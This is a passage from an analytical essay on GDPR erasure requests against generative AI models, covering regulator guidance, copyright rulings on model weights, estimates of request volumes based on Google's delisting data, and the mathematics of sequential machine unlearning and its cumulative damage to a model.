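The CNIL's guidance is more useful here. It recommends that developers of generative models prepare an internal procedure for querying the model, for example with a list of carefully chosen questions, to check what it may have memorised about a person. The company should tell Marta in advance which details would help it find her data. If it confirms that the model has stored her data, it must tell her. If it finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling her that it is "not impossible" that the model has memorised her data. If she asks for a copy of her data and the company cannot locate everything,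 it should send her the results of its investigation, including example outputs that contain her data.

Often the most accurate answer will be "not impossible", which makes it hard for Marta to ask a company to erase something that neither of them has found. The CNIL makes the duty to consider retraining depend mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do. On that approach, an uncertain finding that a model contains a criminal conviction could justify more work than a certain finding that it contains an old address.

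### What copyright courts have said about weights

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, where they must decide whether a model contains a copy of someone's work. This is difficult because models do not store text and images as a hard drive does, yet they can reproduce exact training content when prompted (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), the Munich Regional Court found that trained models can contain copies of copyrighted works. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the court held that memorising a work in the weights is already a reproduction under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, and that outputting the memorised fragments is a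 further reproduction and a communication to the public. The lyrics were present only as probability values, but the court thought it was enough that people could make them perceptible by technical means. This is close to the EDPB's reasoning about machine-readable encodings, and it counts against Hamburg's token argument, since software also splits song lyrics into fragments. Okoń critically examines whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction.

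A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs during the trial, leaving one copyright claim, that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but rejected the claim because the model had never stored the photographs.

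The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence of outputs that matched the lyrics of well-known songs, which a model is especially likely to memorise because they appear on many websites. The London court no longer had to decide whether any output copied a photograph, though it partly upheld Getty's trade mark claims over Getty and iStock watermarks in generated images. Each court made a finding about one developer's models and particular works, so neither finding settles whether a different model contains Marta's address.

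The CJEU now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian company that runs news portals claims that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser considers "the trained model in itself" separately from the copies made before and during training, under a heading stating that training involves acts of reproduction. But he advises the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible because he regards them as hypothetical, since nothing suggests that Google trained its models on these articles. He also warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional. His Opinion does not bind the judges, who are only now starting to deliberate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26*, 2026). If they follow his advice,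 this case will not decide whether a model's weights can contain a copy.

Even a clear ruling would be only an analogy, because copyright and data protection law protect different things. In *Like Company* the Advocate General stresses that the press publishers' right covers an article's form of expression, not the facts in it. A chatbot that mentions Marta's theft in its own words may not infringe the newspaper's right, but it still discloses her conviction. Finding a copy of the court report in the weights would be strong evidence that they contain personal data, because the report names her, but finding no copy would not rule out that they do.

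Copyright and data protection law also differ in what they permit. Szpunar thinks that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining generally allows developers to train on protected works. That exception gives them no legal basis for processing personal data, and a newspaper that licenses its archive to a developer cannot consent on behalf of the people in it. The burden of proof differs too. GEMA had to show that the models contained its members' lyrics, whereas a developer that wants to call its model anonymous must show that the risk is insignificant for everyone.

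### False statements about real people

*Like Company* also shows that a model's summary can include details that are not in the source. One of the publisher's articles reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, the answer described critics who feared for the dolphins and a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The article mentioned neither the critics nor the pool, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, not 1,000.

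The invention was fairly harmless, but it was about a named person. The CNIL considers that outputs relating to an identifiable person can be personal data whether or not they are accurate, and the EDPB likewise includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. The GDPR's right to rectification assumes that personal data can be wrong. A false accusation of theft could also do Marta more harm than a true one.

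The CNIL sets two limits. First, the user is responsible for an output that comes from the model's inferences about personal data in the prompt, not from its memory, as when an employer pastes in Marta's CV and asks whether she seems honest. Second, if a model trained on anonymous data generates clearly labelled fiction and a character happens to share a real person's name, whether the GDPR applies depends on the circumstances.

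Many invented claims fall between these cases. Suppose a user types only Marta's name, and a model with little information about her generates a false claim that she was convicted of fraud. The model did not memorise the claim, and the user did not supply it. The accusation came entirely from the company's product, so it would be odd to hold the user responsible, and the company is the better candidate.

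Erasing such a statement is harder than classifying it. Sometimes it has a source in the training data, as when a web page reports Marta's theft next to someone else's fraud and the model confuses the two. The company can then put that page in the forget set. If there is no source, the forget set is empty. In the notation used earlier, the target of unlearning becomes

$$A(D \setminus \varnothing) = A(D)$$

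which is the training procedure that produced the model in the first place. Exact unlearning would give the company an equivalent model that is just as likely to invent a conviction. Deleting the true pages about Marta might not help either, since a model with no information about her still has to predict a next token and may make something up.

The company can still erase the false answer from its conversation logs, caches and stored memories. Beyond that, it can only stop the chatbot from producing the answer again, with a filter or by training it to decline. One objection to suppressing Marta's real address is that the data remain in the weights. That objection is much weaker for a false statement that nobody ever put there, as appears true of some of the outputs in the privacy group noyb's complaints against OpenAI.

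False outputs also expose a gap in the anonymity test, which protects only people whose data the developer used for training. A model could pass the test and still produce a false accusation against someone who appears nowhere in its training data. That accusation would be personal data once generated, so a company cannot assume that its chatbot is outside the GDPR because the underlying model is anonymous. For people who do appear in the training data, the EDPB at one point asks authorities to check that no output relates to them. Taken literally, this would make the model behind almost any chatbot fail the test, because most chatbots will produce something about a named person if asked.

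### Testing for Marta's address and conviction

The company should first check whether the chatbot searched the web. If the address disappears from the answers when an engineer switches search off, it probably came from one of the directory sites, and the weights may contain nothing about Marta. The company would then need to deal with any copy of the page in its search index or cache, and Marta would also need to write to the directories.

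If the model still gives the address with search switched off, the engineers can run the matched comparison with invented addresses. With forty copies in the training data, the real address will probably score much higher. The EDPB and the CNIL would then have good reason to treat the model as containing her personal data, while the Hamburg authority would treat the matter as a problem with the model's outputs.

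It is less certain that the model contains Marta's conviction, because the report of it appears only once in the training data. If the model says "yes" when asked whether she has a criminal record, that proves little, since it could be guessing. If it names the right court and year when given only her name, it has almost certainly memorised something. If it does so only after someone types in the first paragraph of the report, the company can reasonably argue that people are unlikely to learn about her past this way.

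Other facts could change either result. If hundreds of people share Marta's full name, a sentence about a theft may not identify her unless the model also gives her town. If the company had removed duplicate pages before training, the address might have appeared in the training data as rarely as the court report. But software that looks for exact duplicates would miss directories that format the same entry differently.

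The company's decision to publish the weights could matter most. Suppose the model gives the right address only once in a thousand attempts. On its own servers, the company could limit the number of questions and block the answer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid both restrictions, and has about a 63% chance of seeing the address at least once in a thousand attempts. They would still have to tell it apart from the wrong answers, which is easy if the right address recurs while the wrong ones vary, but much harder if the model gives some other address more often.

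## How many erasure requests to expect

Marta's letter won't be the only one the company receives. A developer can deal with five valid requests a year separately, but if it gets thousands, it needs a method that still works after the thousandth edit. The company can count the requests it has already received, but anyone planning ahead or judging a developer from outside needs a proxy. The best available one is Google's record of delisting requests, which covers more than ten years of people asking Google to stop giving out information about them.

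### Requests and URLs

Google opened its request form in May 2014, the month of the *Google Spain* ruling. By mid-February 2025 it had received 1,728,375 requests naming 6,809,234 URLs, about four per request, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. The two totals are easy to confuse. Marta would send Google one request with forty-one URLs, whereas a chatbot company would probably treat her letter as a single case. The number of people can also differ from the number of requests. In one Croatian case, somebody asked Google to delist a single 2003 article on behalf of every family member it mentioned.

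Google had delisted 51.3% of the URLs it had finished reviewing, and roughly 900,000 more were still pending or needed further information. Fortune (2018) reported a share of 43.4% in February 2018, and by May 2019 it was 45%. All three percentages are cumulative from 2014, so Google must have delisted more than 51.3% of the URLs it reviewed recently. A rough calculation from the totals gives nearly 60% for mid-2019 to early 2025.

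The 2026 numbers come from *„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google* (2026), a report on Google's latest data in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. The earlier rows are differences between Google's weekly running totals.

| Period | Requests | URLs | URLs per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months, from May 2014 | about 260,000 | about 940,000 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | about 124,000 | about 572,000 | 4.6 |
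| 2021 | about 179,000 | about 689,000 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | about 177,000 | about 814,000 | 4.6 |
| January to mid-October 2026 | 246,600 | 729,000 | 3.0 |

Google's first year was exceptional because people who had wanted to make such requests for years all wrote at once. It received 27,441 requests in the first few days. A chatbot company that opens an easy-to-find erasure form could see a similar surge, and the average for later years would then underestimate the number of requests in its first months.

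Demand fell after that and has since recovered. Google has received about 26,000 requests a month in 2026, up from fewer than 15,000 in 2024. The number of URLs has risen only from about 68,000 to 77,000 a month, so the average request now names fewer pages. For a model developer, the number of requests is more worrying than the number of URLs, because each request starts its own one-month deadline.

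### Who asks, and for what

Google also analysed the first five years, up to May 2019. About 502,000 requesters had asked it to delist 3.2 million URLs, and after the busy first year the volume settled at about 47,000 a month. That figure must be a number of URLs, though people often quote it as a number of requests. In 2018 Google received only about 10,300 requests a month, which named about 47,700 URLs.

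Private individuals made 84% of the requests in that analysis and 90.7% of the requests since January 2016 in Google's later breakdown. Politicians and government officials made fewer than 2%. Most requesters are therefore like Marta, and they have similar complaints. Directory sites and social media accounted for 29% of the URLs, and pages about people's legal history, mostly news reports, accounted for another 21%.

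Google's delisting rate varied widely by subject. It delisted 42,395 of the 49,537 URLs reported from one French telephone directory, or 86%. The rate was 20.7% for pages about someone's professional life and 3.4% for political activities. A developer's share of valid requests may therefore differ from Google's average of about half. It will probably be higher if most of the requests are about old addresses.

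The 10,000 most active requesters, about 2% of the total, named 34% of the URLs. They averaged more than a hundred each, compared with about four for everyone else. One such person could give an AI developer a large forget set in a single request.

Google cut the time it took to decide on each URL from 85 days in 2014 to 6 days in 2019, well within the GDPR's one-month deadline. That is encouraging for a developer's legal team, though after deciding, Google only had to remove a link.

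There is also a limit to how much time a company can save by automating its replies. In October 2026 a Milan court ordered Google to overhaul its handling of right to be forgotten requests by 15 November, after members of the digital rights association Algopolio sought a collective injunction. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, the court found that Google relied too heavily on uniform, automated replies to meet its duties on erasure and objection under the GDPR. A developer that receives thousands of objections would be unwise to answer them all with the same paragraph about legitimate interests.

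### Poland and California

National figures can change quickly. Poles asked for about 23,400 URLs to be removed from search results in 2025, around 70% more than the roughly 13,800 in 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), which cited the newspaper before it published those figures, reported the 13,800 as requests and gave nearly 24,200 requests for 2025. At this year's Polish average of a little over three URLs per request, the 2025 total would be about 7,000 requests.

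The increase has not been steady. From January to mid-October 2026 Poles sent Google 4,800 requests about 16,100 URLs, slightly behind the pace of 2025. But the monthly number of URLs jumped from 1,159 in July to 2,056 in September. Specialists who spoke to Rzeczpospolita attributed the jump to a campaign against Meta over deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements by Rafał Brzoska, head of the parcel company InPost. A news story about chatbots and criminal records could cause a similar jump in requests to a model developer.

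A more dramatic comparison is California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), run by the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy. It lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker, a business that collects and sells personal information that people did not give it directly. The platform opened on 1 January 2026, and 325,000 people had signed up by July, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). The total had passed 500,000 by 25 August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026), and 550,000 by the beginning of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

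In nine months, the number of Californians who made requests was three times the number of requests Google received from all of Europe in 2024. Convenience is the most likely reason. A European who writes to Google has to list each URL and explain what is wrong with it, while a Californian fills in one form that reaches more than 650 companies. CalPrivacy also reports that at least 100 brokers each deleted information about 70% of consumers. If that share holds for everyone who signed up, the forms led to at least 38 million deletions.

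DROP sends these requests to brokers, not to AI developers as such. But CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) explains that brokers must disclose each year whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI systems, so a Californian can find out which brokers did so and follow up. An equally simple form for AI developers would be harder to build, because brokers match people by phone number, email address and similar identifiers, and a newspaper's report of Marta's theft contains none of these.

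In the 2025 enforcement action, the EDPB found that a majority of the 764 responding controllers had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Larger organisations generally received more, and customers were more likely to send requests than citizens dealing with a public body. A small company that sells a specialised model to hospitals may well receive fewer than ten a year, but the company behind a popular chatbot almost certainly receives more.

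### Why the proxy may be too high or too low

Developers can expect fewer requests than Google receives, mainly because a search engine can find nearly any public page about a person, while a model has memorised only some of those pages, and few that appeared just once in its training data. Many people who write to a developer will therefore learn that it can find nothing about them in the model's weights.

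One weakness of this argument is that people who request erasure are not a random sample. Someone who complains to a chatbot company has often seen the chatbot produce something about them. Many also want to remove directory entries, which a model is more likely to have memorised because they are repeated. Models have probably memorised data about a much larger share of requesters than of the population, though it is hard to guess how much larger.

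Copyright claims, however, could increase the number of unlearning edits. Van der Sar reports in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that Google's public report counts 17.9 billion URLs that rights holders have asked it to remove from search, and that the raw data contain another 3.4 billion since early May 2026. That is about 3,000 times the number of URLs in Google's privacy requests up to February 2025. Article 17 gives a publisher no right to have a novel erased, so these notices do not count as erasure requests. But if a publisher persuades or forces a developer to unlearn the novel, the developer edits the same weights that it edits for Marta's request, and any damage adds to the damage from her edit.

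Most of the URLs that November's largest sender reported were not in Google's index in the first place. A developer could likewise expect bulk demands to remove works that its model never memorised, and it would have to test the model to confirm this.

Google's privacy totals also leave out much of the automated traffic. In July 2017 Google stopped counting automated spam requests sent through its form and by other means, and it deleted earlier ones from its figures, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. Someone still has to identify and discard these requests. People can just as easily use software to write to AI developers, and a request written that way is valid if it is made for a real person with a real complaint.

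Finally, Google's record concerns one search engine, whereas a developer may offer several models. If five models have memorised Marta's address, her letter requires five edits. This makes more work for the engineers, but each model is still edited only once for her request, and accumulated damage depends on the number of edits to each model.

### An illustrative scenario

Suppose that 1% of Google's 47,000 monthly items reach one model developer as erasure requests, and that half of them are valid. The half is close to Google's grant rate. The 1% is an invented number, and nothing in the delisting record supports it over a larger or smaller one. The yearly total of valid requests is then

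$$12 \times 47{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 2{,}820$$

or 235 a month. The developer would also have to examine and answer the other 235, the invalid ones.

The yearly total is proportional to each assumption. It would be about 2,540 if the valid share were 45% and about 3,380 if it were 60%. The share of items that reach the developer matters more, because a plausible guess could be ten times too high or too low. The last column uses the 2026 volume of about 77,000 URLs a month.

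| Share reaching the developer | Valid requests a month | Valid requests a year | Valid requests a year at the 2026 volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 24 | 282 | 462 |
| 1% | 235 | 2,820 | 4,620 |
| 10% | 2,350 | 28,200 | 46,200 |

At 0.1% the developer handles about one valid request per working day, and a small team could look into each one. At 10% it handles more than a hundred a day, and checking by hand whether the model has memorised each item would take a sizeable department.

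All these numbers count each URL as a request. If people wrote to the developer as they wrote to Google in 2018, with 4.6 URLs per letter, the 2,820 items would arrive in about 610 letters. The developer would make about 610 edits a year if it put everything about a person into a single forget set, or 2,820 if it edited the model separately for each page. The higher number is the more cautious one to compare with the sequence lengths researchers have tested.

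The developer can also reduce the number of edits by grouping requests. If it collects them for a month and unlearns them together, it makes twelve edits a year of about 235 items each. Even with the extended three-month deadline, it could collect only about 705 items at a time. The count for a model resets to zero only when the developer replaces that model with one trained without the erased data.

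## How unlearning changes a model and why the damage adds up

Each edit is usually a short extra round of training, whether the chatbot company edits its model 12 times a year or 2,820 times. Engineers define a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as they want, and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce it. Many of the side effects of unlearning come from the choice of loss.

### Gradient ascent

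The simplest loss reverses training. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the text it sees, and gradient ascent lowers it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $x$ the start of a passage, $y$ its continuation, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. For Marta's address, $x$ might be "Marta lives at" and $y$ the street and number. Reducing the loss makes the model less likely to produce the address.

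Nothing in the formula says when to stop. Ordinary training has a floor, because a probability cannot exceed 1. But a probability can always get closer to zero, and its logarithm then falls without limit, from −4.6 at 1% to −13.8 at one in a million. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute excessive unlearning to the factor $1/p$. The factor is 2 when the model gives the street name a probability of 50%, and 1,000 once unlearning has cut that probability to 0.1%. So the method keeps pushing on tokens it has already made very unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that in a simple classifier the push stays about the same size however far unlearning has gone, and the weights move away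 from their starting point at a steady rate.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model's utility quickly drops to zero and it produces gibberish. The quality of forgetting also falls after a brief improvement, because the goal is to match a model that never saw Marta's pages. That model would answer a question about her address with a fluent wrong guess, not gibberish. Engineers can stop before the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern, so a company would have to find it again for every request.

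### Adding a retain term

The usual fix is to train on ordinary text at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$D_r$ is the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets. A common variant replaces $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}$ with the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities on the retain texts have moved from the original model's. This trains the model to keep its original predictions on those texts, even where they were poor.

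The retain term protects only what the retain set covers, and engineers usually use a sample of the remaining data. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, warn that utility drops significantly on whatever the sample leaves out, and that a developer may lose access to its original data as licences expire. If the sample consists of English news and encyclopaedia articles, no term in the loss measures whether the model is getting worse at Portuguese recipes.

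The two terms can also pull the weights in opposite directions. When the forget gradient is much longer than the retain gradient, their sum mostly follows the forget gradient. Ren and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to scale both gradients to length one before combining them so that neither dominates.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it keeps only the worse ones:

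$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. As the address becomes less likely, the fraction approaches zero and so does the loss. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

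$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the address is a tenth as likely as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The push to forget the address therefore weakens as the address becomes less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

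Zhang and colleagues prove how much this helps in a simple case, logistic regression on forget examples that hardly overlap. Over $t$ steps, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to $t$, while NPO moves them a distance that grows like $\log t$. Running ten times as many steps therefore moves the weights ten times as far with gradient ascent, but adds only a roughly fixed distance with NPO.

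That result concerns a single request, and the weight starts again at 1 for each new forget set. The choice of reference matters here too. Suppose Marta's former flatmate later asks the company to erase the same address. If the engineers use the already edited model as the reference, the weight on the address goes back to 1 and they lower the address's probability a second time. If they use the original model, the weight is still about 0.02.

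### Ordinary words and related knowledge

The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a forget loss on the court report lowers "the", "court" and "convicted" along with Marta's name. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call the tokens that carry the targeted information forget-specific and the rest structural. Suppressing structural tokens does nothing for Marta and can damage the model's general command of language. The remedy is to give each token $x_t$ in the forget set a weight $z_{x,t}$ between 0 and 1:

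$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) = \sum_{x \in D_r}\sum_t \ell_r(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta) + \sum_{x \in D_f}\sum_t z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $\ell_r$ and $\ell_f$ are the retain and forget losses on one token, given the tokens before it. The weights are hard to find. Some methods pay for annotations or train extra models, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Yüce and colleagues learn the weights during unlearning, counting a token as forget-specific if the model can suppress it and still do nearly as well as possible on the retain set. A house number should easily meet this condition, unlike a common word such as "the".

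Repetition makes this problem worse. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that when many requests contain similar text, their gradients line up and drive the probability of the shared tokens towards zero. Erasure requests are likely to be similar, since many concern directory entries and news reports of court cases. Their method, FIT, skips chunks of text that closely resemble earlier requests, unless removing a chunk noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. The loss check is necessary because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look almost the same to a similarity measure, and skipping the second as a duplicate would leave Bob's data in place.

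Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove. Wang and colleagues measure this with a dot product. If $R$ is the model's prediction error on other text, one small unlearning step changes it by approximately

$$R(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}) - R(\theta) \approx -\,\eta\,\nabla R(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A negative dot product means that the error on other text rises. For gradient ascent, they found that the harm to other data followed the forgetting closely in both size and timing. It was greatest in the early layers of the network, which they associate with general knowledge.

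Knowledge close to the target is probably most at risk of damage. For Marta, that might be her town, the local court or other people with her surname. The abstract of *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which concerns image generators, reports that generic protection is not enough for concepts near the target. A retain set drawn at random from web text may contain nothing about Marta's town.

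### Interference and drift

Everything so far could happen with one request. A sequence adds interference between edits. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, describe two ways in which a later update can disturb an earlier one. It can partly reverse the earlier deletion, or it can push further in a direction that has already cost some utility. To a first approximation, an update $\Delta\theta$ changes the forget loss of an earlier request $i$ by

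$$\langle g_i, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of that earlier loss. Only an update perpendicular to $g_i$ leaves it alone. The retain term can cause a reversal as well, since it trains the model to predict text that may resemble what it was meant to lose. If that happens to Marta's address, the company may believe it has complied while the chatbot is giving the address out again.

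The targeted knowledge can also move within the network. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, tracked which channels (the individual outputs of a layer's components) mattered most for that knowledge over 20 requests. By the last five requests, the channels that mattered most at the start accounted for only a small share. Other parts of the network had taken over, so suppressing the original channels once was not enough.

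Finally, the weights drift away from the values that pretraining gave them. If $u_j$ is the total shift from request $j$, then after $k$ requests

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_0\|^2 = \sum_{j}\|u_j\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

After 100 shifts of equal length at right angles to one another, a model's weights are 10 times as far from where they started as after one shift. If all 100 shifts point the same way, the weights are 100 times as far. Overlapping requests bring the total closer to 100 times.

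Damage probably grows faster than the distance a model's weights move. At the end of training, a small move in most directions does little damage, and near that point the damage tends to grow with the square of the distance. On that rough model, 100 equal-sized edits in perpendicular directions do 100 times the damage of one, while 100 in the same direction do 10,000 times. This would explain why a first edit can seem to do almost no damage.

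### Losing the ability to forget

Repeated unlearning can progressively weaken a model's ability to forget while its general performance stays stable. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this plasticity collapse in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*. In what they call forward failure, unlearning works less and less well on later requests. In backward failure, data from an earlier request comes back without being shown to the model again.

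Their explanation starts from directions in the space of weights that successive requests share. If the push to forget outweighs the pull of the retain set there by at least a margin $\rho$ each time, then $k$ updates amplify any component $w$ in those directions:

$$\|A_k A_{k-1}\cdots A_1\, w\| \ge (1+\rho)^k\,\|w\|$$

Here $A_j$ is the matrix by which update $j$ multiplies the weights. With $\rho$ at 1%, the factor after 235 requests is more than 10. The model stays usable only if later updates limit this growth. Either they avoid the shared directions, so new requests have little effect, or they move the weights back along them and partly undo earlier deletions.

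The proof covers linear models and networks that behave almost linearly, and the experiments used image classifiers. Shi and colleagues expect the mechanism to apply to language models but did not test it there. If they are right, a company that watches only its benchmark scores will miss the problem. To catch it, the company would have to retest earlier requests after every new one.

### What the remedies do

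One family of remedies restricts the direction of each update. Belieni and colleagues' method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), uses the fact that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. COP records the main directions of the inputs that earlier forget sets produced in each layer, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and removes them from the new gradient $G$:

$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

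Changing the weights along $\tilde{G}$ does not affect the layer's output for an input that lies within the recorded directions, so its output for Marta's old pages stays exactly as it was after her request. The company can do this without keeping those pages. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* applies the same idea to NPO, but with stored directions taken from earlier gradients.

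Projection reserves some of a layer's directions for each request, and later updates cannot use them. In Belieni and colleagues' experiments, each request could reserve up to 256 directions per layer. At that maximum, a layer with 4,096 input directions would be full after 16 requests, and no further update could change it. To fit 2,820 requests, each could reserve only one direction, unless the requests overlapped heavily. Reserving fewer directions leaves earlier deletions less well protected. Belieni and colleagues say that COP is not enough on its own for legal compliance.

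Another approach leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small add-on matrix, for the deletions. One adapter per request would keep the requests apart but would leave the company with thousands of them. Gao and colleagues' method, O³, uses a single adapter and adds a penalty for overlap between its new directions and those of the previous request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \big\|A_{t-1}^{\top}A_t\big\|^2$$

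In this formula $A_t$ is one of the adapter's two matrices after request $t$. A detector compares each question with the unlearned material and decides how strongly to apply the adapter. Questions about recipes should go to the untouched model, so utility can stay high. But the untouched model still contains Marta's address and will answer any question about her that the detector misses. The method suppresses the address rather than erasing it, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the adapter off.

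Engineers can also update only some of the weights. FIT switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and edits only the 25% of layers where it changes most. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects individual parameters with masks that change during training, and adjusts the strength of unlearning to how the requests relate to one another. Belieni and colleagues object that separating the parameters does not separate their effects, because every question passes through the whole network. Wu and colleagues' method can also recover capacity. It turns channels down instead of changing the weights, and later partly reactivates those that matter for general performance and show little connection to past requests. The original weights, which still contain the information, stay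 on the company's servers here too.

Drift has a more direct remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. The image-generator study found that regularisation of this general kind was crucial after it traced the collapse in utility to drift. It has an obvious cost for erasure, since $\theta_0$ is the model that memorised Marta's address. Xu and colleagues note that too much drift makes a model collapse and too little leaves it open to attacks that recover the deleted data.

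The last option avoids the sequence altogether. For each new request, the company goes back to the original model and unlearns everything at once:

$$\theta_k = U\big(\theta_0,\; D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_k\big)$$

If the company restarts from the original model each time and unlearns every request so far, no error carries over from one edit to the next. But the forget set keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues report that earlier methods already struggled to remove 10% of a small test dataset, though erasure requests would make up a far smaller share of web-scale data. The company would also have to keep every page that people had asked it to erase, and an original model trained on those pages, which is an awkward way to honour Article 17. It could avoid keeping old pages by grouping each month's requests and applying them to the current model, but the model would still go through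 twelve successive edits a year.

### How small losses compound

If each edit costs a constant fraction $c$ of the model's utility and the losses multiply, the share left after $n$ edits is

$$(1-c)^n$$

A loss of 3% sounds tolerable for one request, but after 20 requests only 54% of the utility remains, since $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. Turning the formula round gives the largest loss that each edit may cause if the company accepts a total loss of 5%:

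$$c = 1 - 0.95^{1/n}$$

The table applies both formulas to the 20 requests and to the yearly totals from the illustrative scenario.

| Edits | Utility left at 3% per edit | Largest loss per edit for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly batches) | 69% | 0.43% |
| 20 | 54% | 0.26% |
| 610 (one per person) | practically none | 0.0084% |
| 2,820 (one per item) | practically none | 0.0018% |

It hardly matters for the last column whether losses multiply or simply add up. Dividing 5% by 2,820 also gives about 0.0018%.

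The assumption that every request causes the same percentage loss is much weaker. When Belieni and colleagues applied NPO with a retain set to a small language model, five successive requests reduced its remaining utility by about 1.3%, 2.7%, 7.5%, 7.4% and 16.8%. Extrapolating from the first loss would have predicted that 93% of the original utility was left at the end, but only 68% was. With COP, the first request reduced utility by 7.9% and each later one by about 1.8%. Those later losses are close to the constant loss in the formula, though 12 edits at 1.8% would still leave only about 80%. Losses can also level off. With FIT, a score for how closely the model matched one that had never seen the deleted data fell during the first 120 requests, then barely changed through request 300.

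The answer also depends on what the company counts as utility. After those 300 requests, FIT's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 65.56, against 65.97 for the comparison model. Spread evenly, that is a loss of about 0.002% per request, close to the per-request budget for 2,820 requests. FIT's matching score on the retained data fell from 1 to 0.71 over the same requests, or about 0.11% per request, more than 50 times as fast. MMLU also understates severe damage, because a model that guesses at random among four options still gets about 25%.

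A budget this small is also impossible to check one request at a time. A loss of 0.0018% would lower that MMLU score by about 0.001 points, far less than the uncertainty of 0.34 points that Xu and colleagues give. Engineers could measure the damage only after hundreds of edits, when undoing it would mean restoring an older copy of the model and reprocessing every later request.

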